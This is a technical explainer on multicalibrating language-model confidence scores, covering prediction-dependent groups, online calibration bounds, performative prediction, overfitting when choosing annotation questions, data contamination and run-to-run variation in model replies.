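In the systems described so far, patches change scores but not groups. But a patch can also change groups if an annotation question includes the current score, as in "This answer has a score of 80%. Is that too high?" If a patch lowers the score to 60%, the model gets a different question about the same case and may answer differently.

When a group depends on the adjusted score, its membership rule is a function *g(x, v)* that returns 1 if case *x* belongs to the group when its score is *v*, and 0 otherwise. If the model's answer can change with *v*, the group is prediction-dependent. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra studied such groups in 2003 as "forecast based checking rules", and several papers from 2022 onwards included them in the definition of multicalibration. The gASCE of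 such a group covers the cases for which the model answers yes when shown their current score.

### Asking again after every patch

The squared-error proof rules out the procedure going round in circles, with one patch moving cases out of a group and the next moving them back. The argument below is derived from that proof, but Detommaso and colleagues do not state it as a theorem.

Suppose the system repeats the question after every patch. At the start of a round, each case has one score and therefore one reply. The cases that share a reply and a score form an ordinary set *S*, and patching *S* by its bias *d* lowers the mean squared error by P(*S*) × *d*², as before. Repeating the question then changes some entries in the group table, but the mean squared error depends only on the scores and labels, which stay the same. The next round therefore starts from the lower error, and the procedure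 still stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds. When it stops, every group meets the tolerance, with membership taken at the final scores.

Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, prove a more general result. Their algorithm uses functions *c(f(x), x)* that depend on both the score and the case, and it evaluates them at the current score in every round. It limits the average of *c* × (score − label) instead of the squared gaps, and it stops after on the order of 1/α² updates. The functions are allowed to jump as the score changes.

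Suppose again that 1,000 answers start with a score of 0.8 and 780 of them are correct. The answers fall into three types that the system cannot see directly. The table gives each type's score and, in brackets, the model's reply when asked whether that score is too high. Answers that get a yes form one group, and those that get a no form another. The tolerance is 0.005.

| | 200 answers, 30% correct | 300 answers, 80% correct | 500 answers, 96% correct | Mean squared error |
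|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 (yes) | 0.8 (yes) | 0.8 (no) | 0.172 |
| First patch | 0.6 (yes) | 0.6 (no) | 0.8 (no) | 0.152 |
| Second patch | 0.3 (no) | 0.6 (no) | 0.8 (no) | 0.134 |
| Third patch | 0.3 (no) | 0.6 (no) | 0.96 (no) | 0.121 |
| Fourth patch | 0.3 (no) | 0.8 (yes) | 0.96 (no) | 0.109 |

The middle 300 answers return to their starting score of 0.8, which the model again classifies as too high. But 80% of them are correct, so their bias is zero and the procedure stops. The final score is calibrated among the answers whose score the model classifies as too high, even though that classification is wrong.

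If the system had asked only once, at the start, the first two types would have stayed together in the yes group with a score of 0.6. The groups would be fixed, like any others based on the initial score, and the guarantee would cover the model's opinion of that score, 0.8, but not of the final score. The mean squared error would be 0.139 instead of 0.109.

### What the repeated questions cost

Only cases whose score has changed need a new query, and the system can reuse stored replies. The example takes 2,200 queries: 1,000 at the start, then 500, 200 and 500 after the first three patches. The fourth patch needs none, because the system already has replies for those cases at a score of 0.8. If the question didn't mention the score, the example would take 1,000 queries. At most, the system queries the model about each case at every score on the grid, which is 201 queries per case for a tolerance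 of 0.005.

New cases in everyday use also take longer to score. The system can send ordinary annotation questions all at once, but here it has to apply one patch before it knows which score to put in the next question. For an answer of the middle type, the score goes from 0.8 to 0.6 and back to 0.8, which takes two queries in sequence.

The groups also depend on the labels. The first patch sets the score to 0.6 because 300 of the 500 answers in the yes group are correct. If 310 had been correct, the next question would have included "62%", and the model might have sorted the answers differently. With ordinary questions, a few different labels would change the patches but not the group table.

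When groups depend on the adjusted score, the same labels help to form a group and then measure its error. This matters when the calibration sample stands in for a larger population. Deng and colleagues therefore use a new labelled sample in each round. They note that when data is scarce, one can reuse a single sample with techniques designed for repeated analysis of the same data.

The dependence is limited, however. When scores are restricted to a grid, "Is this score too high?" stands for a fixed set of questions, one for each possible score. The labels determine only which of these questions the system asks, not the reply to a question such as "Is 62% too high?" for a given case. At a tolerance of 0.005, one prediction-dependent question therefore behaves roughly like 201 ordinary ones, which someone could write down in advance.

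### Scoring answers one at a time

Prediction-dependent groups have a more fundamental drawback in online forecasting, where cases arrive one at a time for *T* rounds and the forecaster must score each case before learning its outcome. The guarantee has to hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses.

Online error is usually a running total. It is the absolute difference between the sum of the scores and the number of correct answers at each score value, added up over all values. With several groups, the error is the largest of the groups' totals.

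A simple strategy has an error of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup> over *T* rounds. Suppose the forecaster knows the true probability that each answer is correct and rounds it to one of 100 values. Over a million rounds, rounding adds about 1,000,000 / 100 = 10,000 to the error. Each value gets about 10,000 answers, and chance shifts the number of correct ones by about √10,000 = 100, which adds another 10,000 across all the values. Using more values reduces the rounding error but increases the error from chance, so 100 is about the best choice.

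Without groups, a forecaster can reduce its calibration error by slightly misreporting probabilities. Suppose the answers scored 0.60 so far include 20 more correct answers than that score implies. The forecaster can then assign 0.60 to the next thousand answers whose true probability of being correct is 0.58. Each falls short by 0.02 on average, and the total shortfall of 20 cancels the excess.

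Foster and Vohra proved the *T*<sup>2/3</sup> bound for ordinary calibration in 1998. Dagan and colleagues were the first to lower the exponent, in 2025, but by an unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T<sup>2/3</sup>*.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that prediction-dependent groups make this kind of cancellation useless. In its hard example, each case comes with its true probability *x*, so the forecaster could simply report it. Three groups cover every round, with a small margin η that is of order 0.01 for a million rounds:

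- overshoot, where the score is at least *x* + η;
- undershoot, where the score is at most *x* − η;
- roughly honest, where the score is within η of *x*.

The thousand answers with a true probability of 0.58 now belong to the overshoot group. Their shortfall of 20 is in that group and the excess of 20 stays in the honest group, so the two don't cancel. Every round in the overshoot group adds at least η to that group's expected error, always in the same direction. A forecaster who seldom deviates avoids this error but accumulates chance errors in the honest group. Whether the forecaster deviates often or seldom, some group has an expected error of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup>.

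Self-annotation by a perfect annotator would produce groups close to these. An annotator who knew the true probabilities and labeled each score too high, too low or about right would sort the cases in just this way.

| Setting | Best known upper bound | Best known lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | *T*<sup>0.6629</sup> | *T*<sup>0.5439</sup> |
| Fixed number of prediction-independent groups | Same rate as ordinary calibration | Same rate as ordinary calibration |
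| Three prediction-dependent groups | *T*<sup>2/3</sup> | *T*<sup>2/3</sup> |
| Prediction-independent groups, about (log *T*)³ of them | *T*<sup>2/3</sup> | *T*<sup>2/3</sup> |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, *T*<sup>2/3</sup> is 10,000 and *T*<sup>0.6629</sup> is about 9,500, so the proven advantage of ordinary calibration is about 5%. The true advantage could be much larger, since nobody knows where the best rate for ordinary calibration lies between *T*<sup>0.5439</sup>, which is about 1,800, and *T*<sup>0.6629</sup>.

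The result in the second row comes from running a separate calibrator for each pattern of answers. Three yes-or-no questions about a case have at most eight patterns of answers, so a system can run eight calibrators and send each case to the one for its pattern. Each group is a union of some of these patterns, so its error is at most the sum of their errors. The number of calibrators doubles with each added question, so the rate holds only if the number of groups stays fixed as *T* grows.

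With prediction-dependent groups, the system needs the model's pattern of yes-or-no responses to choose a calibrator, but it needs the calibrator's score to get those responses. Suppose that for some answer, the calibrator for "too high" would give 0.6 and the calibrator for "not too high" would give 0.8. If the model says that 0.8 is too high and 0.6 is not, each calibrator gives a score that puts the answer in the other calibrator's group.

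### Keeping the score out of the membership rule

Designers can avoid the repeated queries by defining groups without the adjusted score. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, published in October 2026, does this when correcting judges, which are language models that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The score is the judge's confidence that the person prefers the first answer. The groups represent known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, answers in a certain position, or answers from the judge's own model family.

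These groups compare one answer with the other, so the system must decide which answer to call A and which B. The paper requires an ordering rule independent of both the human preference and the score, such as alphabetical order of the models that wrote the answers. According to a footnote, this keeps group membership unchanged after calibration.

If A were instead the answer that the judge favours, a patch could change which group a pair belongs to. Suppose the first answer is longer and the judge gives it a score of 0.55. That answer is A, so the pair belongs to the group "A is longer". If a patch lowers the score to 0.45, the judge favours the second answer, which becomes A, and the pair leaves the group even though neither answer has changed. Choosing A by alphabetical order avoids this because the patch doesn't change which answer comes first alphabetically.

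The condition is stricter than the proof requires. An ordering based on the judge's initial score would also keep the groups fixed. An ordering based on the adjusted score would work too, if the system recomputed the groups after every patch. The only essential requirement is that the groups not depend on the human preference, because a new pair has no label.

### When the outcome responds to the score

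In all these cases the labels stay fixed while the scores change. The proof no longer holds if the score affects whether the answer is correct.

Suppose a model answers a question again whenever its first answer has an adjusted score below 0.5, and the new answers are right 80% of the time. If the score is 0.5 or higher, the system keeps the first answer, which is right 30% of the time. *Y* refers to the answer the user finally receives. No single score is calibrated, because any score below 0.5 is too low and any score of 0.5 or higher is too high.

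Patching now alternates between scores of 0.8 and 0.3 forever. At 0.8, the system keeps the first answers and the mean squared error is 0.46. A patch to 0.3 would lower the error to 0.21 if the outcomes stayed the same. But at 0.3 the model answers again, 80% of the new answers are right, and the error is 0.41. The next patch, back to 0.8, would lower the error to 0.16, but the system then returns to the first answers and the error is 0.46 again. Because the error no longer falls in every round, it cannot be used to limit the number of rounds.

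A fixed calibration sample would not reveal the problem. If all its labels refer to first answers, the procedure settles on 0.3 and the score is perfectly calibrated on the sample. But in use, answers with that score would be right 80% of the time.

Researchers call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the question of whether such predictions can be accurate to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions to a forecast can make it wrong.

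### Choosing the score at random

Random scores partly solve the problem. Suppose the system randomly gives 40% of these answers a score of 0.49 and the other 60% a score of 0.50. The share of correct answers is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, and the average score is 0.496. A user who sees scores rounded to one decimal place always sees 0.5, which matches the share of correct answers.

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a similar puzzle in which it rains exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%. No deterministic forecasting rule can be calibrated against such weather. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that random forecasts can be calibrated whatever the weather does.

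In Foster and Hart's method, the forecaster tracks, for each forecast value on a grid, how many more rainy days there have been than predicted. If no value has a total of exactly zero, there are two neighbouring values with too much rain at the lower one and too little at the upper one. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with the probabilities set so that their past errors cancel on average. The expected record then hardly gets worse, whatever happens the next day.

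That guarantee assumes the weather cannot react to the number the forecaster has drawn, but in the re-answering example the system acts on that number. Foster and Hart note that exact calibration can fail when a forecast leaks in this way. It does fail here, since 80% of the answers scored 0.49 are right but only 30% of those scored 0.50 are. The ASCE, measured separately at each value, is about 0.062, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.25.

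A weaker property, which treats nearby scores as nearly the same, still holds. One measure of it is calibration distance, the total amount the scores would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. In the example, if the outcomes stayed the same, raising every 0.49 to 0.50 would make the scores perfectly calibrated, an average change of 0.004 per answer. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) reports that a forecaster can keep this distance below 2√*T* + 1 for every sequence of outcomes without using randomness.

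Perdomo extends the idea to groups. The method runs an online multicalibration algorithm for *n* rounds, acts on each round's score, and observes the outcome. The final system picks one of the *n* past scoring rules at random for each new case. For ten groups and 100,000 rounds, the theorem limits each group's error, multiplied by its share of cases, to about 0.04 with 95% probability. The method needs no assumption about how outcomes respond to scores, but the labels must come from a system already acting on its scores.

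Perdomo's method covers predictions that change outcomes, but not ones that change the cases themselves. The final answer may be a new one, so annotated groups would have to depend on the question or the first answer.

Second, the example for ten groups assumes that membership changes continuously with the score. Membership in a group defined as "score below 0.5" jumps from 1 to 0 between the two scores in the example. All the group's members have a score of 0.49, and 80% of them are right, however close together the two scores are. A model's yes-or-no answer to "Is this score too high?" could jump in the same way. Using the model's probability of yes as a weight might avoid the jump, but that probability need not change smoothly either.

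### Making the response gradual

A designer can randomise the response instead of the score. Suppose the model answers again with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the score. The share of correct answers is then 0.8 × (1 − *p*) + 0.3 × *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*. This equals *p* at 8/15, so a constant score of 8/15 (about 0.533) is exactly calibrated.

As *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains, Grunberg and Modigliani proved in 1954 that when the outcome responds continuously to the prediction, some prediction always equals the outcome it produces. The graph of a continuous response from scores between 0 and 1 to outcomes between 0 and 1 must meet the diagonal, where score and outcome are equal. The hard threshold at 0.5 makes the response discontinuous, and its graph jumps over the diagonal without meeting it.

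Patching may not reach a calibrated score even when one exists. With the gradual rule, collecting new labels after every patch moves the score from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, ever closer to 0.533. If the chance of answering again instead falls from 1 to 0 between scores of 0.4 and 0.6, a calibrated score still exists at about 0.514. But patching from 0.5 moves the score to 0.55, 0.425 and 0.74, and then it alternates between 0.3 and 0.8 forever.

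Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, find a similar threshold for prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels that should contain the right one with a stated probability. The threshold depends on *L*, a limit on how much the distribution of cases and outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the predictor. If *L* is 1 or more, a method with a finite amount of data can guarantee coverage at the stable point only if its lists always include every label. If *L* is below 1, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − *L*)², which is about 4 for the gradual rule (*L* = 0.5) and 100 at *L* = 0.9. This result doesn't directly apply to confidence scores, but both examples fit the pattern, since the steeper rule has *L* = 2.5.

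### Calibrated scores that lead to worse answers

Even when a calibrated score exists, it may be a bad choice. The random mix of 0.49 and 0.50 leads to 50% correct answers, and the gradual rule leads to 53%. A constant score of 0.4 with the original threshold is badly calibrated, but it makes the model answer every question again, and 80% of the answers are correct.

Perdomo proves that this conflict can be severe even when accurate prediction is the only goal. In one example, the calibrated scores are always close to 0.5 and have a mean squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible for that problem. Always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 would influence the outcomes and reduce the error to 0.01. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work by Oesterheld and colleagues that reached much the same conclusion.

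A better solution for the re-answering system is to ask for two scores. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a forecast stops influencing its own target if it is conditional on whatever it would otherwise affect, such as the action taken in response. Here, one score would estimate the probability that the first answer is right, and the other the probability that a second answer would be. Scores of 0.3 and 0.8 are both calibrated, whichever answer the user receives, and they show that the model should answer again. Each score can be patched with the ordinary procedure, using its own groups, if someone labels both first and second answers for the calibration sample.

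## Choosing the questions from the data

The patching proof covers only the labelled cases in the calibration sample. For the extension to new cases, Detommaso and colleagues refer to Roth.

### From labelled cases to new ones

Suppose someone checks an already fixed score on *n* fresh labelled cases from the same source as the new ones. For each question, they average *g(X)* × (*Y* − *f(X)*) over the sample. This estimates the group's share of all cases multiplied by its bias, and chance makes the estimate a little too high or too low.

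For a single group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the probability of an error larger than *t* to 2 exp(−*nt*²/2). For |*G*| groups, the probability that at least one estimate is off by more than *t* is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2|*G*| exp(−*nt*²/2). Setting this sum equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for *t* gives a limit that holds for all the groups at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

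error ≤ √(2 ln(2|*G*|/δ) / *n*).

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.027 for one question and 0.037 for twenty. The nineteen extra questions raise the limit so little because it grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, not the number itself.

The limit is weaker for rare groups. In a group with 10% of the cases, an error of 0.037 in the group's share times its bias could mean an error of 0.37 in the bias. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to only the 1,000 or so cases in the group lowers this limit to 0.12. Both are worst-case limits. If about 80% of the answers in the group are right, the typical chance error is 0.013.

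### Three ways to choose the questions

In the formula, |*G*| has to count every question the sample could have led someone to choose, including those nobody asked. A provider that chooses twenty questions before collecting any labelled cases can therefore use |*G*| = 20.

Questions written after reading prompts, but without seeing labels, have the same guarantee as questions fixed in advance if the prompts come from a separate collection. This is an easy precaution because unlabelled prompts are easy to get. If the prompts come from the calibration sample itself, the writer still can't choose questions to fit chance patterns in the labels, and the risk is probably small, but no equally simple guarantee applies. A writer who can tell which answers are right effectively has the labels, and a language model that writes questions may have some idea of which prompts are hard.

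StableBeluga2 generated the 2024 taxonomy's 23 categories from dataset questions, apparently without using labels. Detommaso and colleagues do not say whether those questions came from the calibration set or the test set. If the categories were independent of the calibration sample, they would require about as much calibration data as twenty fixed questions. If they were based partly on test questions, the test set was not completely fresh. The MMLU categories are closer to questions fixed beforehand, because they condense an existing list of subjects.

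The main risk comes from using the labels to search for questions that expose errors, because the search can find errors that are due to chance. Suppose a score of 0.8 is right for every kind of case, and someone tries 1,000 meaningless questions, each of which gets a yes for a random 100 of the 10,000 cases. On average, 80 of the 100 answers in such a group are correct, but in the worst group only about 67 are. A patch for that group would lower the score to about 0.67, which is about 0.13 too low for new cases.

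In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe Freedman's well-known simulation of the same mistake. Freedman kept the variables that looked statistically significant, then ran a regression on them using the same data. Relationships appeared significant in the regression even though none existed.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that choosing questions from the data does limited damage if the choice uses little information about the sample. If the earlier analysis can have only *N* different results, the probability that a later conclusion fails to hold for new data rises by at most a factor of *N*. For example, if a researcher tests 50 candidate questions and learns only whether each one's bias exceeds some threshold, there are 2<sup>50</sup> possible sets of results. If the researcher then writes 20 new questions, the number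 of questions in the formula becomes 20 × 2<sup>50</sup>, which raises the limit from 0.037 to 0.091. A researcher who reads all the wrong answers can't use this calculation, because nobody knows how much information they took in.

The table applies the formula to 10,000 labelled cases with δ = 0.05 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| How someone chose the questions | Questions to count | Limit on the error |
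|---|---|---|
| Twenty, fixed beforehand or written from separate prompts | 20 | 0.037 |
| Twenty, chosen with 2,000 of the cases and checked on the other 8,000 | 20 | 0.041 |
| Twenty, written after 50 yes-or-no replies about the sample | 20 × 2<sup>50</sup> | 0.091 |
| Any question of 20 tokens | about 10<sup>94</sup> | 0.21 |
| Any question of 40 tokens | about 10<sup>188</sup> | 0.30 |

Splitting the sample, as Fedorova and colleagues did for their text-feature groups, is by far the cheapest way to use labels when choosing questions.

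Dwork and colleagues offer another way to reuse the same test data many times. In their method, an analyst explores a training set freely but can query the test set only through an algorithm. If the training and test results roughly match, the algorithm only confirms the match. Otherwise it returns the test result with random noise added. These answers reveal so little about the test set that it can stay reliable for a number of queries that grows exponentially with its size, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

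### Why short questions limit overfitting

The limit of 0.21 holds for any search over 20-token questions. There are about 10<sup>94</sup> such questions, but there are 2<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>3,010</sup>, ways to sort 10,000 cases into yes and no. A search that could use any of these groupings could put all the correct answers in one group. With the annotating model fixed, 20-token questions can produce only a tiny fraction of them.

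Each extra token adds ln 50,000, or about 10.8, to the logarithm in the formula, so the limit grows roughly with the square root of the question's length.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that long prompts can overfit as badly as this counting suggests. For prompts meant to make a model answer correctly, they prove that the sample must grow in proportion to the prompt's length if results are to hold on new cases for every model and every kind of data. With 10,000 cases and a 50,000-token vocabulary, their theorem gives an example in which a prompt of about 4,000 tokens does at least 90 percentage points better on the sample than on new cases. The proof uses a model built for the purpose, so it doesn't show that ordinary models are this easy to exploit.

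Counting all 20-token questions also makes the bound looser than necessary, since nearly all of them are gibberish. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by giving every possible question a probability before anyone looks at the labels. In the formula, ln |*G*| becomes −ln *P(q)*, where *P(q)* is the probability of the chosen question *q*, so a plausible question loosens the bound less than an odd one.

A language model can supply these probabilities. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, did this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They built a short prompt for each class one token at a time, always adding the token that most improved accuracy on the training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best prompts had an error of 2.3% on the training images and 2.8% on new ones.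 Counting all possible prompts guaranteed an error below 12.8%, and the PAC-Bayes bound lowered this to 6.3%.

When Akinwande and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones, accuracy fell on both the training and test images, so the prompts had not memorised the noise. But short prompts still overfit small samples. With 20 training images per class, the CIFAR-10 error was 2.0% on the training images and 13.8% on new ones.

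In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) describe an experiment that parallels annotation more closely. They searched automatically for a yes-or-no question that would get Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify hate speech in online comments. A search for accuracy alone produced a 30-word question that listed race, religion and other characteristics, with an error of 8.7% in training and 14.1% on test comments. A search for the lowest PAC-Bayes bound produced "Is this hate speech?", with an error of 13.1% in training and 11.2% on test comments. The search tried each question on at most 160 comments, so the difference on test comments could be partly luck.

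Madras and colleagues also report the probability Gemini assigned to each question, given a short description of the task. The log probabilities were −17.4 for the short question and −83.3 for the long one. With these values and 10,000 cases, the group-bias formula gives limits of 0.065 and 0.13. Both are lower than 0.21, even though the 30-word question has more than 20 tokens.

A random test set won't reveal every kind of overfitting. According to *TextReg* (2026), prompts optimised on one dataset often grow longer and accumulate instructions that suit only particular examples. Such a prompt may still work well on held-out cases from the same dataset but fail on harder or slightly different tasks. The bounds above don't cover this failure, because they assume that new cases come from the same source as the sample.

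### How many labelled cases fitting needs

Fitting a multicalibrated score takes more data than checking a fixed one. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (April 2026), on the order of ε<sup>−3</sup> log |*G*| labelled cases are enough to keep the error below ε, compared with ε<sup>−2</sup> for ordinary calibration, ignoring other logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.05 and twenty questions, the multicalibration figure is about 24,000 cases, before constants.

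The exponent of 3 comes from an example with about 1/ε kinds of case, whose probabilities of a correct answer rise in steps of roughly ε. The groups in the example prevent a multicalibrated score from merging neighbouring kinds, so the procedure has to estimate each probability to within about ε. Each of the roughly 1/ε estimates takes about 1/ε² cases, which gives about 1/ε³ cases in total. For ε = 0.05, that means about 20 estimates with 400 cases each, or 8,000 cases.

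The patching procedure has not been proven to achieve this rate. The best result comes from an online method that goes through the sample one case at a time and then averages all the scoring rules it used, so the final score is partly random. The original 2018 procedure is proven to work with on the order of ε<sup>−7</sup> cases, which is 1.28 billion at ε = 0.05. That is a worst-case guarantee, and real applications probably need far fewer.

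With only a few questions, the system can simply treat each pattern of replies as a separate cell, as in the online setting, and use the share of correct answers in each cell as its score. This takes on the order of 2<sup>|*G*|</sup> × ε<sup>−2</sup> cases. At ε = 0.05 and ignoring constants, it needs about as much data as the general method for five questions, and much more data than that method for larger numbers of questions. Twenty questions have 1,048,576 possible reply patterns, so 10,000 labelled cases would leave at least 99% of the cells empty. Many patterns would never occur in practice, but a new case whose pattern was absent from the labelled cases would have no score.

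Adding questions may require even fewer extra cases than the factor of log |*G*| suggests. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, study predictors that estimate *k* linked quantities, such as an average and the typical deviation from it. For two or more quantities, these predictors need on the order of ε<sup>−(*k*+2)</sup> + ε<sup>−2</sup> log |*G*| cases, so the number of groups affects only the smaller term. For two quantities and ε = 0.05, the first term is 160,000 and twenty questions add about 1,200. Their theorem doesn't cover predictors that estimate a single quantity, as a confidence score does.

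All these theorems assume the groups are given. If someone uses the calibration sample to find the questions, |*G*| again has to count every question the search could have produced.

### Patches can overfit too

Even with fixed questions, the procedure can fit its scores too closely to the sample. Each patch is a choice of one group, one current score and one new score, so twenty groups and 101 possible score values allow about 204,000 patches. The logarithm of that number is 12.2, so in the counting argument a patch adds slightly more than an extra token in a question does. Using the same 10,000 cases to fit ten patches and then to check the groups raises the limit on the error from 0.037 to 0.16.

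Iterative grouped linear binning, a variant by Detommaso and colleagues, makes three changes to basic patching. The most important is that it patches all of a group's cases above or below a cut-off, instead of only those with one exact score. If 10 cases have the exact score and 60 fall in the larger set, the largest possible standard error of the estimated bias drops from 0.16 to 0.065.

Using larger sets doesn't weaken the goal of perfect multicalibration. If a group's bias is zero below every possible cut-off, it is also zero between any two neighbouring cut-offs, and so at each score value. If some error is allowed, the two conditions are no longer equivalent, because small errors in two large sets can leave a bigger error in the narrow band between their cut-offs.

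The second change is a linear patch, which fits both a shift and a slope. The scores in a larger set differ from one another, so adding the same amount to all of them makes less sense. The procedure converts scores to log-odds, which can take any value, before applying the patch and converts them back afterwards, so the results stay between 0 and 1.

The last change is to stop patching early, either when a patch no longer helps on held-out labelled cases or when the next set to patch is too small. Each patch makes the score more complex, so fewer patches reduce the risk of overfitting.

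The table shows the mean squared error in their ablation study, which tests some of the changes separately. The numbers are averages over four language models. The last row shows ordinary calibration, which uses no groups.

| Procedure | BigBench | MMLU | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA | MathQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic patching | 0.259 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| With linear patches only | 0.252 | 0.260 | 0.258 | 0.342 | 0.200 | 0.224 |
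| With larger sets only | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.237 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.198 |
| With all three changes | 0.242 | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.197 |
| Ordinary calibration | 0.244 | 0.230 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.203 |

Larger sets alone provide 92% to 98% of the total improvement over basic patching. Linear patches alone increase the error on five of the six question sets. All the cases in a basic patch have nearly the same score, so fitting a slope only adds another source of error. Detommaso and colleagues didn't test early stopping alone, so its contribution is unknown. The groups in this study came from clusters of similar text, and the results may differ for annotated groups.

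Without these precautions, basic patching did worse than ordinary calibration on all six question sets. Detommaso and colleagues blame overfitting, but a procedure that stops while large errors are still within its tolerance would also do badly. Their tables don't compare errors on the test set with errors on the calibration sample, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

The improved procedure can still perform poorly with little data. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* compared it with two methods that use no groups, and it failed to beat them mainly on the two smallest datasets. Clusters of similar text may also have been the wrong groups for the biases in that experiment, which depend on how two answers compare. The method from *MCGrad* (2025) beat both ungrouped methods on all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. It starts with no list of groups and uses the labels to search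 for regions where the score is wrong. Using labels to find groups can therefore work well if someone checks the result on other cases.

### When the model has already seen the labels

Everything so far assumes that the labels did not influence the model. This assumption fails if the model's training data contained the calibration questions and their answers, which is known as contamination, even when people fixed every annotation question in advance.

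Suppose half of a benchmark's questions were in the training data. The model gets 95% of those questions right and 55% of the others, or 75% overall. If the initial score is the same for both halves, the procedure moves it to 0.75. New questions are like the unseen half, so the adjusted score is 0.20 too high for them. Labelling more questions from the same benchmark wouldn't fix this. A random split into calibration and test cases wouldn't reveal the error, because both parts would contain the same mixture and the score would look calibrated on the test cases.

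Contamination can also affect the initial scores and the groups. A model may give a high P(True) to an answer it has memorised, so a score of 0.9 on the benchmark may mostly reflect memory. On new questions, the same score would have to come from something else, and nobody has measured how often answers with that score are correct. The model may also be less likely to call a familiar question ambiguous or difficult, in which case the annotated groups partly separate the questions it has seen from those it hasn't.

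Using a separate annotator doesn't rule this out. If Gemma4-31B had learned the answers to MMLU in training, it might recognise a question from the written reasoning and find contradictions mostly where the final answer is wrong. The group would then predict errors better on the benchmark than in everyday use.

Akinwande and colleagues state the assumption for their own bounds, which are valid only if CLIP's image encoder never trained on the images used to choose the prompts. If it did, the bound would have to account for the complexity of the encoder as well as the prompt. For a language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, that would mean counting 2<sup>112 billion</sup> possible models, too many for any realistic sample to make up for. They couldn't check the assumption because CLIP's training data is not public, but they cite an analysis by CLIP's developers which found that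 overlap with test sets had a relatively small effect.

The risk also applies to the 2024 experiments. TriviaQA was available from 2017 and MMLU from 2020, before the four scored models, which date from 2022 and 2023. Detommaso and colleagues don't report checking for contamination. Their comparison of calibration methods may still be sound, since every method used the same answers and initial scores. But the adjusted scores might be too high for unpublished questions.

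The best protection is calibration data newer than both the model and the annotating model, such as recent user questions that experts have labelled or exam questions written after both models' training ended. Sample splitting is still necessary if anyone uses labels to choose the questions, because they can overfit new data as easily as old data. A careful provider would therefore divide recent cases into three parts, one each for choosing the questions, fitting the patches and checking the result. If 4,000 of 10,000 cases are left for the check, the limit for twenty questions is 0.058.

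If the provider trains the next version of the model on those new labelled cases, it can no longer use them to calibrate that version.

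## When the same question gets a different answer

Stored patches are right for new cases only if the system obtains replies the same way it did for the calibration sample. This can be difficult because a model's reply to the same question can change from one query to the next.

### How often replies change

The most familiar cause is sampling. If a model draws its words at random and "yes" has a probability of 0.7, about three queries in ten return "no". *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) ran eight models three times on the same judgments about persuasion. Any two runs of GPT-5.5 agreed on at least 92.8% of judgments, compared with at least 71% for MiniMax-M2.5. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) found that the labels for 0% to 25% of software tests differed between runs, depending on the model and the prompt.

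Setting the temperature to zero should stop a model from giving different answers to the same question, but not every model applies the setting. According to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), its reasoning model accepts the setting without an error, but the setting has no effect.

Where the setting does work, rounding still causes some flips. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. On a busy server, that order depends on which other requests are running. When Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, gave a small model, Qwen3 4B, the same 3,380 benchmark items in a different order, 1.72% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Software that makes the order of additions independent of other requests removed every flip and slowed the model by about 4%.

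Rane also tested server settings that shouldn't affect the output, but they flipped about as many answers as reordering did. About 70% of those flips were in the tenth of items where the model's most probable words were nearly tied. Long mathematical derivations flipped at least 4.5% of the time, and short multiple-choice answers flipped at most 0.41% of the time. A one-word yes or no should therefore be fairly stable.

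Commercial services can be noisier. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero, choosing A, B or a tie each time. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari didn't isolate the causes, and all four models ran on a single cloud platform.

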